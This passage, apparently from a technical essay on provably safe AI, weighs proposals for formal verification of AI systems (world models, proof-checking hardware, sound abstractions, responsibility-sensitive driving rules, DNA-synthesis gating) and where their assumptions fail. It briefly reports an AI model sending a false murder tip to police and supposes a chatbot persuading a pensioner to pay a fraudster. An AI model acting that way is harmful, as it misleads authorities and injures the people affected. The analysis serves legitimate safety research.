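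An AI system that reliably carries out one dangerous plan therefore has to know much less than a verifier that must bound the effects of all plans. Proponents can answer that a gatekeeper does not have to understand every plan, because it can refuse those it doesn't understand. That is a good answer, but even for a single plan, the verifier has to predict effects that the AI system can ignore. For example, an AI system running a factory for profit has to predict the factory's sales, but not what its waste does to a river.

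Harm does not require an accurate model either. Claude sent the false murder tip without carrying out any reliable plan against the Philadelphia police. The reply is most convincing for AI systems that are dangerous because they are competent across many long tasks. For those, Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's own world model and using it to check the agent, though someone would still have to find out what that model leaves out.

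### Whether every safety method assumes as much

The remaining reply, which Ammann gave Hatfield-Dodds, is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

Testing does rely on such beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its safety driver may later fail more than once per million miles, because people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. They also cite bridges as historical evidence for the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4%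 per decade.

But some safety methods need weaker assumptions than others. A block on form submissions would have prevented the false tip, assuming only that the block worked. The block needs weaker assumptions than a world model because it achieves less. It also stops the AI system from submitting useful forms.

Methods can be compared fairly only if they promise the same thing. The reply is right that any method needs information about what forms do to guarantee that an AI system can submit them freely and never cause harm. But this requirement does not show that people should aim for that guarantee when a cruder restriction, or testing combined with close monitoring, would reduce the risk enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio of methods that includes tests that take few resources as well as more ambitious proofs.

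### A simulation of the world

How much of the size gap proponents have to cross depends on which proposal they are defending. The broadest is *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022 under the online name davidad. It proposes a way to build an AI system that would "ethically end the acute risk period", the time during which uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe.

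AI assistants would help people write a formal model of the world and a list of outcomes to avoid. Developers would then train an AI system inside the model and deploy it only after proving that it avoids those outcomes. Kolly and Segerie compare the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and expect people to check the model line by line. The plan depends on three main hypotheses.

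The scientific-sufficiency hypothesis is that developers can train a world model that describes the critical processes accurately enough and is as understandable to people as existing science. The deontic-sufficiency hypothesis is that human survival is very likely if every feature in some set of understandable features stays close to zero, and that an AI system can keep them there. Kolly and Segerie compare this to a person who knows nothing about music but can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. The model-checking hypothesis is that a verified program can establish firm limits on how the AI system behaves in the model. Other AI systems may suggest shortcuts to this program, but a bad suggestion can only slow the program down, not make it accept a false proof.

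According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost several billion dollars. They say the model would only have to cover "quantum chemistry and higher levels". A commenter with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation objected to the word "only". Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a cubic centimetre contains 10²¹ such cubes.

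The plan uses several scales. The model includes chemistry in a room where a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, but not in most other rooms. This saves an enormous amount of computation, but the modellers have to know where the fine detail matters. For example, modellers in 1930 would have had no reason to include the chemistry of refrigerants in the stratosphere.

davidad thought that if any of the hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right for model checking, because a missing proof is easy to notice. It is less convincing for scientific sufficiency, because a model that leaves out an important variable can produce a valid proof and no warning.

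In March 2024 davidad added a note that the draft was largely outdated. His later programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a narrower aim. On an ARIA page, he describes it as building "guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems for high-risk contexts".

### Hardware that refuses to run without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) focus on the machines an AI system could use to do harm. Their provably compliant hardware would carry out an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. A graphics processor, for example, would run only programs that come with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

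Some of the specifications are simple. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Proving this is harder, but the system is digital and people designed it, so most of the relevant facts are available. The model must be large because a modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, but it has the same kind of repeated structure that has helped people verify very large circuits.

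The physical side is less developed. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, and they list formal frameworks for hardware, sensors and tamper detection among the problems still to solve. Such a proof needs a good model of heat, radiation and electromagnetic fields in and around the device. Building that model is a hard physics problem, but it does not require predicting what people believe or how an economy will develop.

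In the same paper, Tegmark and Omohundro also write that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and that social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". These claims require far more, because they depend on models of the human body and society, and equations needed for those models are missing. Omohundro later described something much less demanding, a list of approved DNA sequences.

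Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This inference requires axioms that describe the computer completely, so it fails for an incomplete description of the world. For example, if the axioms do not determine whether a diner is allergic to peanuts, there is no proof that a peanut dish is safe for that diner, even though the diner may be able to eat it without harm. A proof can be missing because the system is dangerous or only because the modellers lack a fact.

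### Well-understood domains

Ammann's 2025 reply to critics has the narrowest scope, covering well-understood, non-chaotic systems such as power grids but not chatbots. Problems that depend on individual people's actions are also less suitable, unless averages can stand in for the individuals.

Averaging can let a model leave out much of the detail. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of running its kettle at a given moment, the expected number is 100,000, and the actual number will rarely differ from it by more than 1,000. A grid model can then use one number for demand instead of a million. But this depends on the households acting independently, which they don't when a popular football match ends and many people put the kettle on at once.

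The remaining gap is also much smaller. The largest nonlinear model in the 2026 competition had 14 connection points and 15 state variables. At the same ratio, a grid with 10,000 connection points would have about 11,000 state variables, roughly 700 times as many. This gap is large, but engineers know the main equations and can measure most of the starting values.

| Ambition | What the model must cover | Size of the step | Main obstacle |
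|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's world simulation | every route to catastrophe, from chemistry to politics | no complete list of variables | unknown equations and missing variables |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's infrastructure | chips, sensors, locks and possible attacks | billions of components, mostly designed and repetitive | proofs about physical tampering |
| Ammann's well-understood domains | one engineered system and its surroundings | roughly 700 times the verified power grid, in the example above | nonlinear models of that size |

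### Feasible for some systems, important for others

Hatfield-Dodds complains, in effect, that advocates switch between closed domains and general AI. He concedes that the arguments for feasibility and for importance often come from different advocates, but they can also appear in one paper. Dalrymple and colleagues begin with AI systems that might threaten human survival, and their examples of what could follow include a chemistry screen, a household robot and a "climate agent" that stabilises the Earth's climate. As quick partial successes, they mention secure logins, remote kill switches and hardware that works only in a permitted area.

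Narrow guarantees can still matter for general AI, because a guarded machine is protected from all AI systems, including those that nobody has verified. A DNA synthesis machine that reliably refuses unlisted sequences will refuse them whether the order comes from a person or a far more capable AI system. Ammann's main defence is that securing critical infrastructure reduces the damage that a hostile person or AI system can do. However, the protection covers only guarded machines, so if one laboratory keeps an old, unguarded synthesis machine, an attacker can use it. Guards on laboratories and power stations also don't stop an AI system from manipulating people in conversation.

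Ammann also argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of tasks. That would require a proof for each application and proofs about how they interact. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. Each data centre acted sensibly to protect itself, but together they caused a new problem for the grid. A proof about one data centre that treated the grid as fixed would not have revealed this problem.

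One critic asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI systems only for tasks whose results they could formally verify. Ammann gives no figure in the essay but says more domains are suitable than one might first think.

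## Whether a small model can safely stand in for a large world

Every proposal for avoiding a full-size world model depends on replacing a large model with a smaller one without hiding a danger. Such a replacement is called a sound abstraction, and Dalrymple and colleagues define its requirements in a footnote.

### Two routes to the next moment

The definition involves a detailed model and an abstract one. The detailed model has a set of states X and a rule f that gives the next state. The abstract model has a smaller set of states A and its own rule g. A relation a assigns to each detailed state the abstract states that describe it. In the footnote, f and g return probabilities, but for simplicity we assume here that f returns one next state and g returns a set of possible next states.

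From any detailed state x, there are two ways to reach a description of the next moment. One is to take a step in the detailed model and then abstract the result. The other is to abstract x and then take a step in the abstract model. The abstraction is sound if, for every x, the second route covers everything the first route produces:

a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

If this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because each step starts from states the abstract model already covers. So if the abstract model can never reach a state that describes an accident, that accident can never happen in the detailed model.

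The condition has two limits. First, if the modellers give some detailed state no description, a(f(x)) can be empty, and the condition then holds trivially because the empty set is a subset of every set. The modellers therefore also have to check that every detailed state has a description. Second, X is itself a model, so proving that A is a sound abstraction of X will not reveal a variable missing from X.

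### A thousand tanks

Suppose 1,000 tanks each hold 50 litres of water, and pumps move water among them in ways that nobody has recorded. Each minute, between 3 and 5 litres flow in from outside and between 2 and 4 litres flow out. A detailed state lists all 1,000 volumes, while the abstract state is one number, the total volume V.

Water that leaves one tank through a pipe enters another, so the internal transfers cancel when the volumes are added up. That leaves only the flows from and to the outside:

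V − 1 ≤ next V ≤ V + 3

The condition for soundness holds whatever the pumps do. After an hour, the total must be between 49,940 and 50,180 litres. The proof uses one variable instead of 1,000 and needs no information about the pumps because, by conservation of mass, they can't change the total.

Suppose the tanks have open tops and hold at most 100 litres each, and the pumps add a net 10 litres a minute to tank 7. The tank is full after five minutes and then spills 10 litres a minute, or 550 litres by the end of the hour. The true total is then at most 49,630 litres, less than the abstract model allows. If the specification requires a firefighting reserve of 49,900 litres, a verifier using the abstract model would prove that the reserve is large enough, even though the tanks would be at least 270 litres short.

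The model fails because it leaves out the level in each tank, which matters once a tank is full. Counting in litres also assumes a constant temperature, because conservation applies to mass. Water expands by about 1.5 per cent between 20 and 60 degrees, which would add some 760 litres to the total without any water flowing in.

To account for the spill, the modellers can change g so that the total may fall by as much as the pumps could spill. This makes the model sound again but loosens the bound. Alternatively, they can keep the small model, prove it sound only for cases where no tank is full, and fit each tank with a float switch that stops the inflow before it fills. This requires 1,000 switches but still no model of the pumps.

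Few systems have such a convenient total. For the others, programs can build an abstraction by dividing the state space into regions and working out which regions can follow which. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which the best algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large, computationally demanding ones more quickly. The paper recommends abstraction only for problems that suit it, because abstraction scales poorly to large models.

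Every method requires showing that the condition holds for every detailed state. That takes either the detailed rule f or a reliable fact about it, such as conservation of mass. Engineers have one or the other for tanks and circuits. Nobody has f for an economy, and money isn't conserved the way water in a tank is, because banks create it when they lend.

### From the laws of physics to a usable model

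For physical systems, f could in principle be fundamental physics, as at Level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models. They suggest building such a model in layers, the way scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. The specification would prohibit the AI system from creating conditions in which the known theories might fail.

The physicist Sean Carroll argued in 2021 that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity for weak gravity, accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. Physicists have tested this combination at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. In the debate over Dickson's essay, Omohundro used Carroll's argument to answer the claim that the natural sciences have no complete set of rules. He added that each branch of engineering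 has its own formal models, which experiments and calculations tie to the fundamental theory.

One commenter disagreed with the last step. In this commenter's experience, physicists make different simplifications for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and choose them by observing how the materials behave. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would not know how it freezes under pressure, or that it can form a dense crystal called ice VII. The commenter expected this gap to be fatal to formal verification.

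Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulation, defended the theory. Gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force are irrelevant to freezing, and the strong force matters only because it holds nuclei together. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, and the theory describing them is among the most precisely tested in science. The commenter argued that, with unlimited computing power, the known equations would give the right freezing point with no adjustment, but probably agreed with the pessimistic view of formal verification. A third commenter pointed out that Carroll claims only that no everyday experiment will contradict the theory, and that he would accept that people need further approximations to use it.

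So the participants disagreed less than they seemed to. Carroll's argument supports the claim that physicists know f for ordinary matter, but it does not prove a limit on the error of each simplification, which a sound abstraction also needs.

A frictionless pendulum illustrates such a limit. Gravity pulls the pendulum back with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle in radians. Engineers often replace sin θ with θ, which differs from it by at most θ³/6. For swings of up to 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the error is at most 0.17 per cent of the angle. Even so, the simplified pendulum runs fast by about one part in 1,600, so after 800 complete swings it is at the opposite end of its path from the real one. Engineers can therefore use the simplification to prove how far the pendulum swings, but not where it will be in half an hour.

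Many of the simplifications scientists use have no such limit. Physicists often calculate a semiconductor's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, with an approximation called density functional theory. Its standard versions underestimate the gap, and for silicon they give only about half the measured value. The commenter who defended the theory took this as a sign of honesty, because researchers were evidently not adjusting their calculations to match experiments. That is fair, but it also means they learned the size of the error from experiments. For a new material, they would have to measure the gap to find out how wrong the calculation was.

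The sceptical commenter also said that engineers overbuild their systems to suppress effects they cannot model. This helps a verifier, because a simple model can be sound when the system is overbuilt. In one common standard for logic chips, an output of 0 must be below 0.4 volts, but the next chip accepts anything below 0.8 volts as a 0. Noise of up to 0.4 volts cannot flip a bit, so a designer can reason about bits and ignore voltages.

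This method fails when someone finds an effect that the margins do not cover. In 2014, researchers demonstrated Rowhammer, an attack in which a program flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows of cells many thousands of times. Reading one cell never changes another in the digital model, but repeated access to a real chip makes charge leak from nearby cells. Omohundro raises this example himself, noting that attackers have used it to extract cryptographic keys and that the problem grew worse as manufacturers packed cells more closely. He proposes modelling the electrical effect formally, working out which access patterns cause it, and rewriting programs to avoid them. Like the float switches, this would keep the small model and enforce the conditions under which it is true.

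### A robot's rubber bat

When nobody can derive a small model from a detailed one, engineers can fit it to measurements. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber on the bat. According to Ammann, the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot played well enough to beat most people. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes the simulated rubber slightly differently, as two joints at right angles, each with a spring and a damper. The developers tried many values for the stiffness and damping and kept the ones that made skills learned in simulation work best on the real robot. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, but none of those against the most advanced players.

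Ammann acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified error bound, and suggests that a runtime monitor could detect when the ball departs from the model and switch to a backup controller. The difficulty of modelling spin shows why a monitor is needed. The developers found that no single damping value suited every ball: underspin needed a value of −103 in the simulator's units, and topspin roughly 0. Controllers trained without this distinction did much worse against real topspin than in simulation. The developers then made the simulator choose the value according to the incoming ball's spin, which solved the problem for many of the robot's specialised skills but not for its general ones. The robot typically returned more than 80 per cent of balls in simulation but fewer in reality, where it often hit the ball just past the end of the table.

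A more detailed fit reduces such errors. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind a Sony robot that competes with professionals. The researchers used data from 277 games, including about 11,000 hits by the robot's bat. Their equations for the ball's flight let drag and lift vary with speed and spin, and a neural network corrects the equations for the bat. When the network receives an unfamiliar input, the program reduces the correction and relies on the equations alone.

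The median error in predicting where a returned ball lands fell from 37 centimetres with a standard older model to 15 centimetres. A quarter of the predictions are still off by about 25 centimetres or more. Most of the error comes from the bat, where a ball may hit the edge or the embossed logo. *Learning Racket-Ball Bounce Dynamics Across Diverse Rubbers for Robotic Table Tennis* (2026) also reports that models with fixed parameters don't capture how strongly the bounce depends on the incoming ball, especially for pimpled rubber.

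A median cannot serve as a safety bound because it places no limit on the worst case. Conti and colleagues left out flights that their equations fitted with an error above 20 millimetres, because these were generally labelling mistakes. That is sensible for building an accurate simulator, but a safety proof would also require checking that none of the discarded flights was a real ball that the model got wrong. Conti and colleagues also warn that a skilled opponent will look for shots that the model handles badly and keep playing them.

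### Learned models with a stated error

Researchers have recently tried to attach guarantees to models learned from data. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual steps. A program collects data from the system, fits a model with fewer variables if the system has too many, and divides that model into a finite number of states. It then designs a controller for the finite model and translates the controller back to the real system, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

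The guarantees are usually probabilistic. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), a controller is at least as likely to succeed in the real system as in the abstract model. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) compresses the state with a neural network, and its abstract model matches the real system only with a chosen confidence. This leaves a small permitted chance that the real system is in an unsafe state while the abstract one is not.

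*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that see through a camera. A network turns the images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. The researchers measure the prediction errors on data held back from training, then use a technique called conformal prediction to set a limit on new errors. With 999 held-back errors, they sort them from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the limit. A new error will stay within it with a probability of at least 99 per cent, provided that it arises under the same conditions as the others. If a plan has 100 steps and the total risk may be at most 1 per cent, the simplest calculation allows each step a risk of 0.01 per cent, which requires at least 9,999 held-back errors.

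*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) computes reachable sets for controllers that take in camera images, using a learned model that generates the image for any given physical state. Its four test problems are small: a braking car, a pole balanced on a cart, a car climbing out of a valley and a pendulum. The pole and cart have four state variables, and the valley car and the pendulum have two each. Even in these problems, a modest range of physical states can produce a wide range of images, which loosens the bounds on what the controller will do. The proof covers the model's generated images, so it applies to a real camera only as far as those images are accurate.

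Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, worked with more varied environments, 57 Atari games. These look complex because the AI system sees only pixels, but the original console had just 128 bytes of working memory. Delgrange and colleagues prove a limit on how far an AI system's average score in a learned model can differ from its score in the real game:

difference ≤ E × (R/γ + K × P) / (1/D − γ)

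E is the average length of a game in steps. R and P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, and K measures how sensitive the predicted score is to small changes in the state. The discount factor γ makes each step's reward count slightly less than the one before. D is the largest factor by which the AI system has increased the probability of any action since it collected the data.

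The theorem requires D to be less than 1/γ. With a typical γ of 0.99, no action may become more than about 1 per cent more likely, and an action the system never took must keep a probability of zero. The limit can also be very loose. Suppose the system has not changed, games last 1,000 steps, the model predicts every next state perfectly, and its predicted rewards are off by 0.001 on average. The formula then allows a difference of 101 points, even though the discounted score cannot exceed 100 if each reward is between 0 and 1.

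In practice, Delgrange and colleagues replaced the strict limit on change with a penalty on large changes. Their program matched or beat strong standard methods on the games. A variant that learned by playing inside its own world model made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the standard methods.

The limit on change is justified because a learned model is accurate where the AI system has been, and a system that plans with the model may go somewhere else. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is fast and safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data.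 Current methods for estimating the model's error, he notes, often assume that the data never change or that the robot has already explored everything.

This is a serious limitation for open-ended action, because the guarantees apply to conditions like those in the data, while the value of a general AI system lies largely in doing things nobody has done before.

### A million choices

The most promising abstraction of society is the average, but it fails when people act together, as the kettle example showed. Even a slight tendency to act together matters.

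Suppose N people each make a yes-or-no choice at even odds, and the correlation between any two choices is ρ. The standard deviation of the share who choose yes is

½ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the choices are independent, ρ is zero and the deviation shrinks as N grows. If they are not, the deviation can never fall below ½√ρ, however many people there are. For a million people, the formula gives these results:

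| Correlation between any two people | Standard deviation of the share, in percentage points | Number of independent people with the same deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.07 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 between people's choices would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two people, but it would make the average of a million choices as uncertain as the average of 100 independent ones.

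A small shared influence can produce such a correlation. Suppose the wording of a news story either raises everyone's chance of choosing yes from 50 to 55 per cent or lowers it to 45. People still decide separately, but the correlation between any two of them is exactly 0.01. A proof that assumed independence would give a probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁶ that the share choosing yes differs from 50 per cent by at least one percentage point. With the news story, the share differs by about five points every time.

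A widely used AI system could have the same effect as the news story. Millions of people may ask the same model the same question in the same week and get similar answers, and a single update can change all those answers at once. If a third of the population uses the system and it shifts their choices by 15 points in one direction, the overall share moves by five points. The modellers could not measure this correlation in data from before the system's release, because the system causes it. A sound world model would have to include the system's influence on all its users at once, rather than a separate small effect on each.

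Something comparable happened in financial markets with much simpler software. In the 1980s, many large investors adopted portfolio insurance, a set of computerised rules for selling as prices fell. Each investor's rule was reasonable if the others did not follow it too. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, and a presidential commission named this kind of selling as one of the causes.

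Designers can sometimes prevent the correlation. If every electric car starts charging when the cheap night rate begins, demand jumps within seconds. British rules that took effect in 2022 therefore require new home chargers to wait for a random time, by default up to ten minutes, so that the load rises gradually. This works because a driver hardly cares whether charging starts at midnight or at seven minutes past. Correlated responses to information are harder to prevent. If a bank is in trouble and a million customers ask a chatbot whether it is, an honest chatbot has to give them all the same answer.

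## Whether cautious bounds leave room for useful action

When modellers don't know how something will behave, they can keep the model sound by including more possible behaviours. An action must be safe under all of them, so adding behaviours can shorten the list of actions a verifier approves but never lengthen it. If the modellers add enough, the verifier rejects everything except inaction, and sometimes it rejects inaction too.

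### A store with a margin of 100 units

Suppose a warehouse supplies a hospital, and its stock is safe if it stays within 100 units of a target. The hospital runs short if stock falls below that range, and deliveries no longer fit if stock rises above it. At each step, demand can shift the stock by up to 5 units in either direction.

If nobody corrects the stock, the possible deviation grows by 5 units a step. A deviation of 100 units after 20 steps is still safe, but 105 after 21 is not, so the guarantee lasts 20 steps. If the manager brings the stock back to the target at the start of every step, the deviation never exceeds 5 units and the guarantee has no time limit. If the manager can correct only 4 units a step, the guarantee lasts 96 steps.

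If the modellers cannot rule out a shift of 150 units, no policy passes, even if real demand never shifts the stock by more than 5 units. A warehouse that starts exactly on target could be 50 units past the limit before anyone can react. Starting elsewhere doesn't help, because the stock would have to be both at least 50 units below the target to stay within the limits after a rise of 150 and at least 50 above it to stay within them after a fall of 150.

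More cautious bounds leave an AI system less room to act. Suppose the system may lend stock to other warehouses, starts each step with its stock on target, and must not let it fall more than 100 units below target. If demand can shift the stock by up to w units, the system can safely lend up to 100 − w units.

| Largest shift the model allows | Largest safe loan per step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 |
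| 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 150 | no policy passes |

The modellers can recover some of this freedom with better evidence about demand, or the owners can build a bigger warehouse. With a margin of 200 units, the system could lend 50 units even if demand might shift its stock by 150.

Cautious safety specifications can also limit a system's usefulness. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative rules that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A system that meets this rule might be able to answer questions, but it is hard to see how it could run a warehouse.

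### People who may do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a nondeterministic model of people, which requires someone to decide which actions a person might take, but not to predict which one the person will take.

The easiest set of human movements to defend is everything a human body can physically do, and it supports some proofs. Suppose a person at the kerb needs at least half a second to get in front of a passing car. If the car detects the movement and starts braking within 0.1 seconds, at 8 metres per second squared, it has 0.4 seconds left to stop. It can therefore stop by the time the person reaches its path if it is travelling at no more than 3.2 metres per second, or about 11.5 kilometres per hour. The proof covers drunk people, small children and people who want to be hit, but a car that relied on it would have to drive at jogging pace through every busy shopping street.

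Even this kind of proof fails when other cars are around. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. They give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, where it can do nothing to stop them from hitting it. They write that forbidding the car to get into such a position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Even a parked car isn't absolutely safe, since other drivers can hit it. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a survey, estimates that if every driver in dense traffic were trying to hit one car, that car would have a collision every few seconds.

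### Drivers who behave reasonably

To prove more, the modellers have to assume more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a formula for how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

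Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, assuming it brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

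The rear car can control its own braking but must assume a value for B. The table below shows the effect of different assumed values when both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ at half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared and b at 6 metres per second squared. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car (m/s²) | Required gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
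|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 39 | 2,450 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,950 |
| unlimited | 95 | 1,080 |

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at roughly 10 metres per second squared, so that row covers ordinary braking. The last row also covers a car that stops much faster because it hits a stationary lorry, since it treats the front car as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this setting because it does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Still, the lane in this example would carry more than half as many cars as in the row above, so the bound reduces traffic considerably but leaves room for useful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since a larger B makes the model true more often but the driving more cautious.

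*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the rules prevent collisions along a lane. The proof covers every acceleration the rules allow. The required gap is no larger than necessary, because in the worst case the two cars stop bumper to bumper.

The rules take little computation because a car can apply them to each nearby vehicle separately. Each vehicle limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit, so 20 vehicles require 20 short calculations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose the rules carefully to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could face contradictory demands, and a program would have to consider all the vehicles together.

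For a car with neighbours on all sides, however, the rules guarantee only that the car never causes an accident, which is weaker than never being in one. Other methods make a similar exception. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a family of methods that compute where other road users could go but leave out any behaviour for which the other party alone would be responsible. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system that uses reachable sets to check a language model's driving decisions. The system guarantees that the car will not collide with other road users as long as they follow the assumed traffic rules.

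### How often drivers break the assumptions

IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions an automated vehicle should make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) explains that such behaviour has to be technically possible and have "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The study took limits for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and other vehicles from recordings of real traffic. Recordings are a sensible source, but they will probably not include a behaviour that occurs once in a million hours.

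Drivers break traffic rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined 14.3 million data points from recordings by Waymo, the driverless-car company, and gave drivers a score of 0.867 out of 1 for keeping a safe distance. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others violated it only slightly. Some of the worst scores came from errors in the data, such as vehicles recorded as overlapping.

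So a model in which everyone keeps a safe distance is wrong about nearly half of all drivers. This particular error does not invalidate Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which does not assume that the driver behind keeps a safe distance. If that driver hits the car, the proof still holds because the car did not cause the accident, but its passengers may still be hurt.

The proof does depend on how hard the car in front brakes, and there is less evidence about that. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) analysed 1,060,119 car-following observations from American highways. It found 17 hard-braking events at a duration of two seconds and only three at four seconds, and describes sustained hard braking as extremely rare, at fewer than 0.002 per cent of observations. But the cameras recorded each car ten times a second. If the analysis kept every frame,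 the observations cover about 29 hours of driving, and 17 events is about one every hour and three-quarters. These counts also don't show how often drivers brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. In the events that the study classed as hard braking, avoiding a collision required an average deceleration of only 1.87 metres per second squared.

How rare violations of an assumption must be depends on the safety target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Suppose the car in front exceeds the assumed limit once in 10,000 hours, and one in a hundred of those cases is fatal. The risk from violations of this one assumption is then one in a million per hour, as high as the total for human drivers, and no proof about the self-driving car's own behaviour would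 reduce it.

Engineers can also prepare for violations without proving anything about them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists driving on the wrong side of the road among the human errors that contributed to collisions. Waymo tries to avoid such collisions or make them less severe, even though another driver causes them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

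Assumptions about people's behaviour are relatively easy to justify in driving. Traffic law already sets out drivers' duties to one another, cameras can record whether they comply, and most harm requires two objects to touch. An AI system that gives advice has none of these advantages. If its model allows a reader to do anything physically possible, no message counts as safe, because a reader could respond to any message by causing harm.

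The exception for harm that other people are responsible for, such as a stranger driving into a careful car, also works badly for advice, where it could exclude the cases that matter most. If a chatbot persuades a pensioner to send money to a fraudster, the pensioner makes the transfer, so a model that excluded every harm people do to themselves by choice would classify the conversation as safe.

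### What a DNA-synthesis machine would have to prove

The longest argument about cautious bounds concerns DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro begin with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread the virus with drones. They propose to block the attack at every stage, including synthesis, where the machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

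They do not state there what the proof has to show, and much of the later argument comes from people making different assumptions about it. Dickson assumed the machine must prove each sequence harmless to people, so he demanded a simulation of the whole body. Without one, nobody could predict precisely what a new virus does. Someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells.

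Hatfield-Dodds read the proposal the same way, which is why he referred to a "thousand years of progress in microbiology". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that scientists have not identified about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans, and that a proof would also require quantum chemistry.

One commenter thought Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals make, pointing out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Dalrymple and colleagues give this as an example of an easy early success, but they separately describe an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a cautious bound. That system's world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which is close to what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had in mind.

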